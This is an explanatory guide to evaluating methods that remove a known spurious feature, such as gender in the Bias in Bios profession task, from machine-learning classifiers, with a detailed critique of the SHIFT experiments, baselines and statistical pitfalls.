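# How to evaluate methods that remove a known spurious feature from a model

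## The problem, the terms and a running example

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples how to sort inputs into categories. Those examples often contain a spurious feature, or confound, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but should not influence the decision. The background in animal photographs can be a confound, as can the hospital that supplied an X-ray. A model that depends on a confound can perform very well on data like its training data but fail on inputs where the confound and the label no longer match. A removal method is any procedure meant to stop a trained model from using the confound, by editing its activations (the numbers that a network computes between input and output), its weights or its training. Testing such a method fairly is harder than it looks, even when the confound is known in advance.

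### How a classifier picks up a confound

A mail-order firm trains a classifier to separate orders from complaints, using last year's letters. By chance, every order was typed and every complaint was handwritten. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce errors on these letters, and using the handwriting would reduce them as well as using the wording. Handwriting is probably also easier to detect, since it shows in every line, so the classifier tends to learn it early. Few errors then remain, so further training does little to make the classifier use the wording. The following year, a customer sends a handwritten order, and the classifier labels it a complaint.

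The firm's pile is a biased set, meaning one in which the confound is correlated with the label. To expose the problem, the firm needs a balanced set, with equal numbers of handwritten orders, typed orders, handwritten complaints and typed complaints. Average accuracy over these four groups can hide very low accuracy in one of them, so evaluators also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group.

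Now suppose an engineer switches off some of the classifier's internal units, and worst-group accuracy rises from 24 to 50 percent. The engineer may not have found the units for handwriting and removed them cleanly, because the biased model does worse than a coin flip on handwritten orders, and merely turning its answers there into guesses would produce a large improvement. Even if average accuracy also rose, the firm might have got the same gain by retyping every letter before classification. The edit might also have destroyed the model's ability to recognise signatures or read addresses, which would not show up in a test limited to telling orders from complaints.

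### The main kinds of removal method

The simplest remedy is to rebalance the training data. The firm can drop or duplicate letters until each combination of label and confound is equally common, or it can keep all the letters and weight them. With N letters in four groups, weighting each letter by N/(4n), where n is the number of letters in its group, gives every group the same total weight in training. Some related methods train directly for accuracy in the group where the model is least accurate. All these methods need at least a few examples of the rare combinations. If there are no handwritten orders, n is zero for that group and no weight helps.

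Last-layer retraining changes only the final weights of a classifier. The last layer typically takes a weighted sum of the activations below it, and that sum may rely on the confound even though the activations also carry the wanted signal. Refitting the final weights on a small balanced set can then shift the reliance from the confound to the wanted signal with little compute. The confound stays in the activations, so any other component that uses them can still rely on it.

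A third family of methods erases a linear subspace of a model's internal activations. The researcher trains a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict the confound from those activations. The probe's weights give a direction in activation space, represented by a unit vector u. The researcher then replaces every activation vector x with x − (u·x)u, which removes the component of x along u. Doing this for k independent directions makes an edit of rank k. After a thorough erasure, no linear probe can recover the confound from the edited activations. A nonlinear probe still might, and so might the model's later layers, since they are nonlinear.

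Finally, one can ablate individual units: set a unit's activation to zero, or to its average over the data, so that it carries no information about the particular input. The unit may be a neuron, a single coordinate of the activation vector. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things at once, which makes them blunt targets. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies finer ones. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a sparse sum of learned directions:

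x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here the v's are fixed directions, the f's are activations that give the strength of each direction for the input x (nearly all are zero for any one input), b is a constant and ε(x) is the remainder that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A direction together with its activation is called a latent, though many papers say "feature". Latents are appealing because a person can often work out what one responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most.

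Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that nearly all earlier work on spurious features depends on labelled data in which the spurious feature predicts the label less well than the intended signal does. This matters when comparing families of methods, because two methods may reach the same accuracy but differ greatly in usefulness if one needs a thousand balanced labels and the other needs none.

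### Three questions for an evaluation

An evaluator should ask first whether deleting the confound from the input would have worked as well. The comparison is with an input-removal oracle, which is a model trained or run on inputs without the confound, such as the firm's letters after retyping. The term "oracle" is loose, because deletion can miss traces of the confound or remove useful material with it, so a good method may sometimes beat this reference point. Where deletion is easy and works, though, editing the model's internals needs some other benefit to justify the extra effort.

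Any edit of that size might also have worked as well. A method's edit budget is how much it may change, measured in units, rank or size of change, together with the labels and search it may use. A matched random control has the same budget but edits units or directions picked at random. If it produces the same gain, the method's selection contributed nothing. A skyline is a comparison given information that the tested method lacks, such as balanced labels for choosing which units to edit. It gives some idea of how much better the selection could have been.

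Two measurements help show what else an edit broke. Clean-task accuracy is accuracy on the intended task for inputs where the confound is absent. Collateral damage is the loss of wanted ability caused by the edit, excluding the accuracy that the confound had supplied. That accuracy is excluded because a biased model gets some answers right only thanks to the confound, and a perfect removal must lose them. An edit has high selectivity if it changes its target a lot and everything else very little. Damage can also occur outside the task. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), a study of demographic bias in language models, notes that completely removing demographic information can harm performance in contexts where that information is relevant. A model that no longer recognises gender may sort professions fairly but choose the wrong pronoun in a translation.

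### The task: guessing a profession from a biography

The running example is a published experiment. Its data are 397,340 short online biographies in English, covering 28 occupations, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected for *Bias in Bios* (2019). They searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with something like a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The job title became the label, and the classifier must predict it from the biography without that first sentence. The median biography has 72 tokens (words or pieces of words). Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 entries, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406.

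Each biography's gender label comes from its pronouns, since people usually write such biographies in the third person. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this binary label is a simplification that erases people who do not fit it.

Their example is an invented nurse called Nancy Lee. Without the sentence naming her profession, her biography still mentions that she graduated from Lehigh University and has experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. "She" and "Nancy" also predict the label because most nurses are women, but only the clinical words are a fair reason to answer "nurse". Real biographies mix the two kinds of evidence more thoroughly. One nurse's biography, reprinted in the online post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, mentions that she spent nearly 18 years at a burn treatment centre and is the mother of two.

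De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the effect of gender as a gap in true positive rates, which is the share of women in an occupation whom the classifier labels correctly minus the same share for men. With names and pronouns left in the text, the correlation between this gap and the percentage of women in the occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86 across their three classifiers. They also proved that such a gap compounds an existing imbalance. Suppose women make up 20 percent of an occupation and the classifier finds 60 percent of the women but 80 percent of the men. Then women are only 0.12/(0.12 + 0.64), or about 16 percent, of the people it correctly identifies, so a recruiter who relies on it would draw from a pool more imbalanced than the occupation.

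Marks and colleagues reduced this task to two professions. Their biased set, which they call the ambiguous set, contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the label perfectly. Their balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, with labels for both profession and gender. The challenge is to train a classifier on only the biased set and have it do well on the balanced set. Reweighting cannot help because the biased set has no male nurses or female professors.

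The classifier is a linear probe on Pythia-70M, an openly available language model with about 70 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. For each biography, Marks and colleagues took the activations at the end of the model's penultimate layer and averaged them over all the tokens. They then fitted the probe to these averages by logistic regression, without changing the language model's weights.

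A biography may contain "she" or "her" half a dozen times, and every occurrence adds to the average. A probe on such averages can perform fairly well by doing something close to counting words. This affects how much the experiment can show about edits to deeper processing.

### SHIFT, step by step

The removal method under test is SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps.

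1. Find the latents that matter. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for the embeddings of Pythia-70M (the vectors that stand for the tokens before any further processing) and for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream (the running vector to which the layers add their results). They then looked for latents with a large effect on the classifier's loss, the negative log of the probability that it gives to the correct label. This search found 67 latents.
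2. Inspect each latent by hand. A person reads the texts that activate it most strongly, looks at the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is switched off, and decides whether it has anything to do with the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant and kept the other 12.
3. Ablate the irrelevant latents by setting their activations to zero.
4. Optionally, train further on the biased set. In this experiment Marks and colleagues retrained only the linear probe, on activations from the ablated model.

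Let m(x) be the loss on biography x, and let a be the activation of some latent. The latent's effect in the first step is defined exactly as m(x | a = 0) − m(x), the change in loss when a is set to zero. Computing this for hundreds of thousands of latents would take far too long, so Marks and colleagues approximated it from gradients, which give the rate at which the loss changes with each activation. They evaluated the gradients at ten points between the actual activation and zero. They then summed the approximate effects over the tokens of each biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the latents whose average passed a threshold.

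Many of the 67 latents simply detect gendered pronouns or names. One latent in the attention output of layer 3, which activates on female-related words in women's biographies and promotes words like "husband" and "née", was removed. Another, in the residual stream, activates on "nurse" and "RN" and was kept. A person can only make these judgements if the units are interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave an average interpretability score of 81.5 to the SAE latents most involved in the biography task and 36.0 to the corresponding neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so other people might have rated both differently.

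SHIFT uses no labels beyond those of the biased set, but it needs a person who knows the intended task. It also leaves the remainder ε(x) unchanged, so any gender information in the remainder survives the ablation. According to the preprint, the remainder accounts for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

### What the experiment compared

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with several alternatives, including concept bottleneck probing, which they adapted from work on medical images. This method restricts the classifier to a short list of relevant concepts. They chose 20 keywords, including "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", took a vector for each from the language model's penultimate layer, and subtracted the average of all 20 from each vector. They then represented each biography by its cosine similarity to each keyword vector, and a linear probe made its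 prediction from those 20 numbers alone. Like SHIFT, the method requires human knowledge of the task but not balanced labels.

The feature skyline replaces human judgement with the balanced set. It ablates 55 of the 67 latents in the circuit found in the first step, choosing those with the largest effect on accuracy at predicting gender on balanced data. The neuron skyline does the same with 55 neurons, but sets them to their mean instead of zero. Editing 55 neurons may not be equal in size to editing 55 latents. Marks and colleagues had also planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

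The balanced-data oracle is a model of the same kind trained on the balanced set with correct labels. Here it is a new linear probe trained on the same unedited Pythia-70M activations. It shows how well such a probe can do when its training data contain no shortcut.

### The results on Pythia-70M

The figures below are from the 2024 preprint. All are percentages on the balanced set.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
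|---|---|---|---|
| Original biased classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Balanced-data oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column shows how often the profession classifier's answers match gender, counting "professor" as "male" and "nurse" as "female". Lower scores are better, down to 50. A classifier whose answers don't depend on gender scores about 50, but so does random guessing, so a low score means little unless the score in the column beside it is high.

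Taken together, the first two columns also determine how the classifier did on each half of the balanced set. Let M be the average accuracy on the groups that match the biased set (male professors and female nurses) and C the average accuracy on the groups that conflict with it. In the matching groups a correct answer agrees with gender, and in the conflicting groups it disagrees. With profession accuracy P and gender accuracy G in percent, P = (M + C)/2 and G = (M + 100 − C)/2, which gives

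M = P + G − 50 and C = P − G + 50.

For the original classifier, M is 99.3 and C is 24.5, so it is almost always right when gender gives the right answer and wrong about three times in four when it doesn't. After SHIFT without retraining, M is 92.5 and C is 84.5. The oracle's M is 92.4, so the fall of nearly seven points in M is about what the classifier had gained from the confound and need not be collateral damage.

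The recovered fraction is a common way to put such results on one scale. It is the accuracy gained by the edit divided by the gap between the biased model and the chosen oracle. For worst-group accuracy, the gap is 91.9 − 24.4 = 67.5 points. SHIFT recovers 51.6 points, or 0.76 of the gap, and retraining raises this to 0.96. Concept bottleneck probing recovers 0.64 and the neuron skyline 0.25. The choice of metric affects the result, since SHIFT without retraining recovers 0.86 of the gap in average profession accuracy.

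The feature skyline deserves more caution than it usually gets. SHIFT and the skyline both have a profession accuracy of 88.5, which Marks and colleagues take as a sign that human judgement picked the latents about as well as balanced labels could. Yet SHIFT is 13 points ahead on worst-group accuracy, which shows that the skyline is not an upper limit. The skyline's figures are also inconsistent. The first two give M = 92.8 and C = 84.2. If the conflicting groups average 84.2 and neither can exceed 100, the worse of them must be at least 68.4, and the matching groups must be higher still, but the printed worst-group accuracy is 62.9. The original classifier's row fits the same arithmetic to within a tenth of a point. Perhaps the worst-group accuracies come from a different sample or run from the averages, but whatever the reason, the 13-point lead is not reliable evidence.

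*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that deleting the gendered words and training on the remaining text works about as well as SHIFT on this task. A commenter under the post distinguishes between testing whether a method works as intended and testing whether it outperforms simpler techniques. SHIFT passed the first test, since the ablations stopped the classifier from relying on gender, but it failed the second on this task. The commenter adds that SHIFT can reveal a confound nobody had noticed, whereas deletion requires knowing what to delete. This advantage doesn't apply when the confound is known from the start.

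### The larger model in the conference version

*Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues was published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The published version repeats all the Pythia-70M figures and adds a control that ablates 55 randomly chosen latents. This left the classifier's scores unchanged at 61.8 for profession, 87.5 for gender and 24.4 for the worst group, so ablating just any 55 latents does not produce the gain. However, the control probably changes the model less than SHIFT does, even though it ablates the same number of latents, because only 12 to 45 percent of the Pythia latents, depending on the component, activate even once in a batch of 512 tokens, and ablating a latent that is already at zero does nothing.

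The 2025 conference version adds the same experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with roughly 2 billion parameters, using SAEs that others had trained and released. The search found 46 latents, and Marks and colleagues judged 43 of them irrelevant. Many layers of this model supported equally accurate probes on the biased data, so the experimenters used the balanced set to choose among them. They took layer 22, where the biased probe generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. They disclose this, and they made no other choice this way, but the large starting gap is partly a result of that selection.

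| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biased classifier | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Random ablation | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Balanced-data oracle | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

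Before retraining, SHIFT looks much worse here than on the small model. Its profession accuracy is 19 points below the oracle's. In the matching groups, the formula above gives 77.5 against the oracle's 95.6, a gap far larger than the confound's contribution. Gender accuracy alone would not reveal this problem, because SHIFT's 51.5 is nearly the same as the oracle's. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the ablations damaged performance on this model.

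Accuracy on the worst group is 50.0%, the same as chance. The arithmetic requires this to be one of the conflicting groups, so the other must be at about 99%. This split suggests that the classifier had begun to favour one profession over the other, perhaps because the ablation shifted the activations while the probe kept its old weights and threshold.

Retraining the probe on the biased set brought profession accuracy back to 95.0 without restoring the reliance on gender. The wanted signal had therefore survived the ablation, but the old probe no longer suited the activations it received. The name "SHIFT" covers both versions, although on this model SHIFT without retraining performs well below concept bottleneck probing and SHIFT with retraining performs above it. The retrained version is the fairer comparison because concept bottleneck probing always fits a new probe.

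## Preparing the biased model and the test data

Most of the numbers in the biography experiment depended on choices made before any edit. The professions, the layer, the training of the probe and the make-up of the balanced set determined how much the classifier could improve and how precisely anyone could measure the improvement. An evaluator should make these choices in order and record them before running a removal method, because they are easy to adjust later in favour of one method.

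### Choosing the confound

Every test example needs a label for the confound, and errors in these labels distort results most in rare groups. Suppose 90 percent of the nurses in a dataset are women and the gender label is wrong for 1 percent of people. Out of 1,000 nurses, 99 men are correctly labeled male and 9 women are wrongly labeled male, so about 8 percent of the apparent male nurses are women. A classifier that relies on gender classifies those women correctly, which makes it look less biased than it is. When labels are doubtful, a test from *SpurCon* (2026), a study of medical images, is useful. The researchers corrupt a set percentage of the confound labels in each combination and measure worst-group accuracy again.

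Ideally, the evaluator can also delete the confound from the input. This is easiest when the experimenter put it there, as with a watermark stamped on photographs. Some confounds are easy to find but also help determine the correct label. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs that a classifier must label by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "no" or "never" are often contradictions. A short program could delete these words, but "he never smoked" would become "he smoked", which might change the correct label.

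### Perfect or partial correlation

When the correlation is perfect, as in the biography experiment, nothing in the training data favours learning profession over gender. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalises this problem for methods that compare several training sets, called environments, to find a signal whose relation to the label stays constant. The paper's quantity γ measures how much the confound's average value differs between environments for a given value of the intended signal. When γ is zero, the intended signal can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

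A single biased set provides no such variation. Unless a method's built-in preferences happen to favour the right cue, it needs outside information about which cue is spurious, such as a person's inspection of latents or a few balanced labels. An evaluation with a perfect correlation therefore measures how well the method uses that information.

A partial correlation leaves some conflicting examples in the training data and tests whether a method can use them. The standard example is Waterbirds, where the classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds and the confound is the background. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that 95 percent of the training birds of each kind appear on the matching background. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but its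 worst-group accuracy on new images was 60.0 percent. The network had apparently memorised the exceptions rather than learned from them to ignore the background, so accuracy on rare training examples is a poor measure of reliance on the confound.

The strength of the correlation can also change which method performs best. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared simple rebalancing with group DRO, a method that gives extra weight during training to groups with high loss. Rebalancing did about as well or better on three of their four datasets. The exception was MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0 percent accuracy on the worst group and the best rebalancing method reached 69.6 percent. They suspect this is because the correlation in MultiNLI is mild, since negation words help with only a small share of the sentence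 pairs. Testing at more than one strength is worthwhile where the data allow it. *AIM* (2025), for example, uses a 95 percent and a 100 percent version of Waterbirds.

### Four separate splits

The evaluator then divides the data into four splits with no examples in common.

1. **Training.** This is the biased set, used to train the classifier and to retrain it after an edit. The balanced-data oracle needs a balanced training set of its own, also separate from the other splits.
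2. **Choosing units.** Here a method ranks latents or fits the direction that it will erase. The split is biased for SHIFT and balanced for a skyline. Fresh examples help because a probe partly fits accidents of its training texts, and units chosen on the same texts would reflect those accidents.
3. **Tuning.** Here the evaluator compares settings such as the layer, the learning rate and the number of edited units.
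4. **Final test.** This split is balanced, and the evaluator uses it once, after fixing everything else.

The splits should not share underlying material either. The usual version of Rotated MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits turned to various angles, uses the same 1,000 digits at every angle. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats this as leaking test data into training and gives each angle its own digits. For biographies, the equivalent precaution is to put everything about one person in the same split.

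Tuning a method on the final test data inflates its score. Suppose a method has 20 possible settings, all with a true worst-group accuracy of 80 percent, and the worst group contains 100 test examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The best of 20 independent measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winning setting would appear to score about 87.5 percent. The inflation is smaller in practice because all the settings are measured on the same test examples, which tends to make their errors correlated. Even so, it is larger for a method with many settings than for a method with few.

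### How many examples each combination needs

The final test set needs enough examples of all four combinations of label and confound to measure accuracy on each. If a group has n examples and the model's true accuracy on it is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points for a group of 100 and 1.8 for a group of 500, which gives 95 percent ranges of about ±8 and ±3.5 points. At 50 percent accuracy, where the uncertainty is greatest, the standard errors are 5.0 and 2.2 points.

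These are also the standard errors of worst-group accuracy if one group is clearly the worst. If several groups have similar accuracies, taking the lowest biases the estimate downward. If four groups all have a true accuracy of 80 percent, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 76 percent with 100 examples per group and about 78 percent with 500. This bias penalises a method with similar accuracy across groups more than one with a single weak group, which is a good reason to report all four accuracies as well as the minimum.

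A comparison of two methods on the same n examples can be more precise than either measurement alone. If b is the number of examples that only method A gets right and c is the number that only method B gets right, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. With n = 500, b = 30 and c = 15, the difference is 3.0 points with a standard error of 1.3 points. If each method were tested on a separate sample of 500, the standard error at accuracies near 80 percent would be about 2.5 points.

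Some published comparisons rely on small test groups. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the usual task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the confound. The test set contains only 180 blond men, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). Idrissi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 86.9 ± 1.1 for group DRO and 85.6 ± 2.3 for training on equal-sized groups. Their error bars cover random variation in training but not the choice of test photographs. If blond men are the worst group, that choice adds a standard error of about 2.5 points to each figure, so the 1.3-point difference between the methods could easily be due to chance.

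The rarest combination limits the size of every balanced split, so the evaluator has to decide how to divide its examples among the splits. The Waterbirds dataset has 831 images of waterbirds on land, with 56 for training, 133 for validation (the split used for tuning) and 642 for testing. Giving the test split the largest share is reasonable, but it makes tuning less reliable, because an accuracy of 87 percent measured on 133 images has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points.

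### Checking that the model uses the confound

A classifier trained on biased data may not use the spurious feature much. A removal method then has little to remove, and an ineffective edit can appear to succeed because the edited model scores well.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, ran into this when they turned the biography experiment into an automatic test of autoencoders. They point out that a probe trained on two perfectly correlated signals must trade one off against the other, and that on balanced data its mean accuracy over the two tasks is at most 75 percent. The limit follows from the earlier formula M = P + G − 50, where P is profession accuracy, G is gender accuracy and M is accuracy on the matching half, which cannot exceed 100 percent:

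P + G = M + 50 ≤ 150, so (P + G)/2 ≤ 75.

The limit holds for any binary classifier, regardless of how it is trained. A mean close to 75 shows that the classifier is almost always right when the two signals agree. The difference between P and G shows which signal it follows when they disagree. The first two columns of figures below come from Karvonen and colleagues, and the last is P − G + 50, the profession accuracy on the conflicting half.

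| Biased probe | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Conflicting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor/nurse | 77 | 72 | 45 |
| Pythia-70M, architect/journalist | 86 | 63 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor/nurse | 64 | 86 | 72 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect/journalist | 69 | 80 | 61 |

All four means lie between 74.5 and 75. The Pythia probes relied mostly on gender and the Gemma probes mostly on profession. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task on Gemma, removing profession to improve gender classification. The reversed task still tests whether an autoencoder separates the two concepts, but it no longer shows the removal of an unwanted bias.

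The mix depends on more than the language model. Marks and colleagues also trained a professor/nurse probe on Gemma-2-2B, at the layer they had picked for its poor generalisation. It was right on only about 36 percent of the conflicting half, compared with 72 percent for Karvonen and colleagues' probe. The training settings matter too. Karvonen and colleagues found that a large batch size (the number of examples behind each update of the weights) brought the Gemma probe's gender accuracy below 55 percent. If such a probe still got nearly every matching case right, its profession accuracy would be about 95 percent, level with the balanced-data oracle in the earlier experiment, and even a perfect edit would have no room to improve it. A smaller batch size produced a more even mix, while a high learning rate made both the direction and the strength of the reliance vary.

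Karvonen and colleagues accepted a pair of classes only if the biased probe reached at least 60 percent on both tasks. Such a rule is reasonable if the evaluator sets it in advance and applies it on the tuning split, but it limits the conclusion to models that rely heavily on the confound. The evaluator should also train several probes from different random starts and compare each group's accuracy with the balanced-data oracle's. If the oracle does badly on male nurses too, their biographies may be harder to classify, and the biased model's low accuracy on them is weak evidence that it uses gender.

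### Which labels each method uses

Two removal methods are comparable only if the evaluator knows what information each one had. In a perfectly biased set, the confound labels match the class labels exactly, so they add no information. For example, if gender perfectly predicts profession, a probe trained on that set to detect gender is the same as one trained to detect profession. A method that must distinguish the two needs more data or human help.

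| Method | Information beyond the biased set and its class labels | Usable if no training example breaks the correlation? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, group DRO | Confound labels for the training examples | No |
| Just Train Twice | None during training | No |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | Only with balanced examples from elsewhere |
| Linear erasure | Confound labels on data where the confound varies within a class | Only with such data from elsewhere |
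| SHIFT, concept bottleneck probing | A person's knowledge of the task | Yes |
| Feature skyline | A balanced set with confound labels | Yes, given that set |

*Just Train Twice* describes a method that trains one model, treats the examples it misclassifies as likely members of the rare groups, and trains a second model that gives those examples more weight. The method fails when the spurious feature is perfectly correlated with the label, because the training data then contain no rare groups.

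Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods on images. They note that only counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method that Bender helped to develop, can work when the conflicting groups are empty. It alters each image until the model changes its answer, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, which fills the empty groups. The teacher may be a human expert or an unbiased model, and a fair comparison has to count the labels it provides as extra supervision.

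### Which data decide the settings

A method that trains without confound labels can still depend on them if they are used to choose its settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine training methods on seven image datasets, giving each method 20 random settings and picking the best one by three different rules. One method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for signals that relate to the label in the same way in every training environment. On Colored MNIST, a set of digits with colour as the confound, IRM scored 51.8 percent and ordinary training 52.0 when settings were chosen by accuracy on data like the training data. When they were chosen by accuracy on data like the test data, IRM scored 70.2 and ordinary training 58.5. IRM had an advantage only when the experimenters had access to the distribution it was supposed to handle unseen.

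Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They also recommended that researchers disclose and limit any tuning on test-like data, and they checked such data at most 20 times per method. They repeated the whole study three times, with new random settings each time, so that their error bars would include the effect of chance in the search for settings.

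Idrissi and colleagues measured the same dependence in worst-group accuracy. They tried 50 random settings for each of seven methods and chose the best setting with or without group labels in the validation set. Choosing without them lowered worst-group accuracy by between 10.4 and 24.4 points, averaged over four datasets. Group labels in training made much less difference. The best method that trained with them averaged 80.5 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for the best that trained without them.

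Recent papers are more open about this. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that all the methods it compares use group labels for the final selection, even those that train without them. Its main results cover only methods that use group labels throughout, and the rest appear separately. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts its eight baselines by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. The researchers gave any baseline they had to run themselves the same tuning budget as their own method.

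When group labels are missing, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy to choose settings. This is a weak substitute if the validation data are as biased as the training data, because matching examples then dominate both classes and a thoroughly biased model scores well on each. Even with group labels, the choice can be unreliable if the validation data contain too few conflicting examples. Delzer and Bender found this when they kept the strong correlation in their validation data, as a hospital with few patients might have to. They argue that many original method papers overestimate practical robustness because they tuned on data with plenty of conflicting examples.

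The biased model's training settings can greatly affect how much a removal method appears to help. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training and got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 percent with standard settings, 21.3 percent with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7 percent when they stopped training early. Idrissi and colleagues used the same type of network, chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, and got 85.5 percent. A removal method that reaches 86 percent could therefore show a gain of 79 points or half a point, depending on which of these models it is compared with.

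When testing a removal method, the evaluator should fix the biased model's settings without looking at balanced labels. If the removal method then uses balanced labels for tuning, the comparison should include ordinary training tuned on the same labels. The batch-size result on Gemma suggests that ordinary training could be a strong competitor. The evaluator should report how many labelled conflicting examples each method used, including for tuning. SHIFT needs none in principle, but it uses them if the evaluator picks the layer or the number of latents by accuracy on balanced data.

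### Other common testbeds

**Waterbirds** allows almost perfect deletion of the background, which is the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset by cutting birds out of photographs with pixel masks and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so an evaluator can use the same masks to replace every background with plain grey. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds but contains about 3.5 times as many landbirds as waterbirds. The test set is therefore not balanced in the sense used here, and formulas such as P + G = M + 50 apply only after the evaluator weights the four groups equally.

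Gender can't be cleanly deleted from **CelebA** images. Signs of it are spread over the whole face, and cropping a photograph to the hair would still leave the hair's length and style. The correlation is also lopsided, because only 2.0 percent of the men in the training data are blond, but most of the women aren't blond either (24.2 percent are). A classifier that used gender alone could therefore do no better than always answering "not blond". Reliance on gender shows up mainly as errors on blond men.

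In **Colored MNIST**, deletion is exact, because converting the images to greyscale removes the colour and leaves the shape of the digit. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) labelled digits by whether they were below 5, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured each image red or green to agree with the label 80 or 90 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent of the time in the test. Ordinary training reached 17.1 percent accuracy on the test, IRM 66.9 percent, and an oracle trained on greyscale images 73.0 percent. The flipped labels cap any model that uses only the digit at 75 percent, so the oracle's score is close to the best possible. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds networks that receive only the greyscale digit or only the colour, which directly measures how well each signal predicts the label by itself.

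Karvonen and colleagues use **Amazon reviews** as a second text dataset, pairing the product category, such as books or CDs, with the sentiment of the review. Deleting sentiment cleanly is not feasible, because removing words like "excellent" and "disappointing" would still leave negative comments like "I sent it back after two days". They left Pythia-70M out of this test because its probes were poor at identifying the product category, the ability that an edit was supposed to uncover.

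## Removing the confound from the input as a reference point

To build an input-removal oracle, the evaluator lists the parts of the input that carry the confound, deletes or neutralises them, and either trains a new classifier on the altered data or runs the existing one on it. This is quick for the biography task because a short list of words reveals most people's gender. The result is harder to interpret because it depends on the list, the classifier, and which layer of the language model the classifier takes as input.

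### Listing the carriers

Researchers delete different words when they scrub these biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed each person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, also removed words such as "husband" and "wife". The list in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* covers pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics, but not first names.

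A list of words that carry the confound will miss some if it is written from memory. One way to find the missing words is to train a second classifier to predict the confound from the altered inputs, look at the words it relies on most, and decide whether each belongs to the confound or to the task. This requires data in which the confound varies within each class, so it won't work on a perfectly biased dataset.

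Replacing each pronoun with a placeholder, rather than deleting it, keeps the sentence closer to its original shape, although the number of placeholders may still reveal something about gender if people write about men and women differently. Another option is to swap each pronoun for its opposite-gender counterpart. This leaves the confound in the text, so it measures the model's reliance on the confound without removing it. Swapping takes some care because "her" sometimes corresponds to "his" and sometimes to "him".

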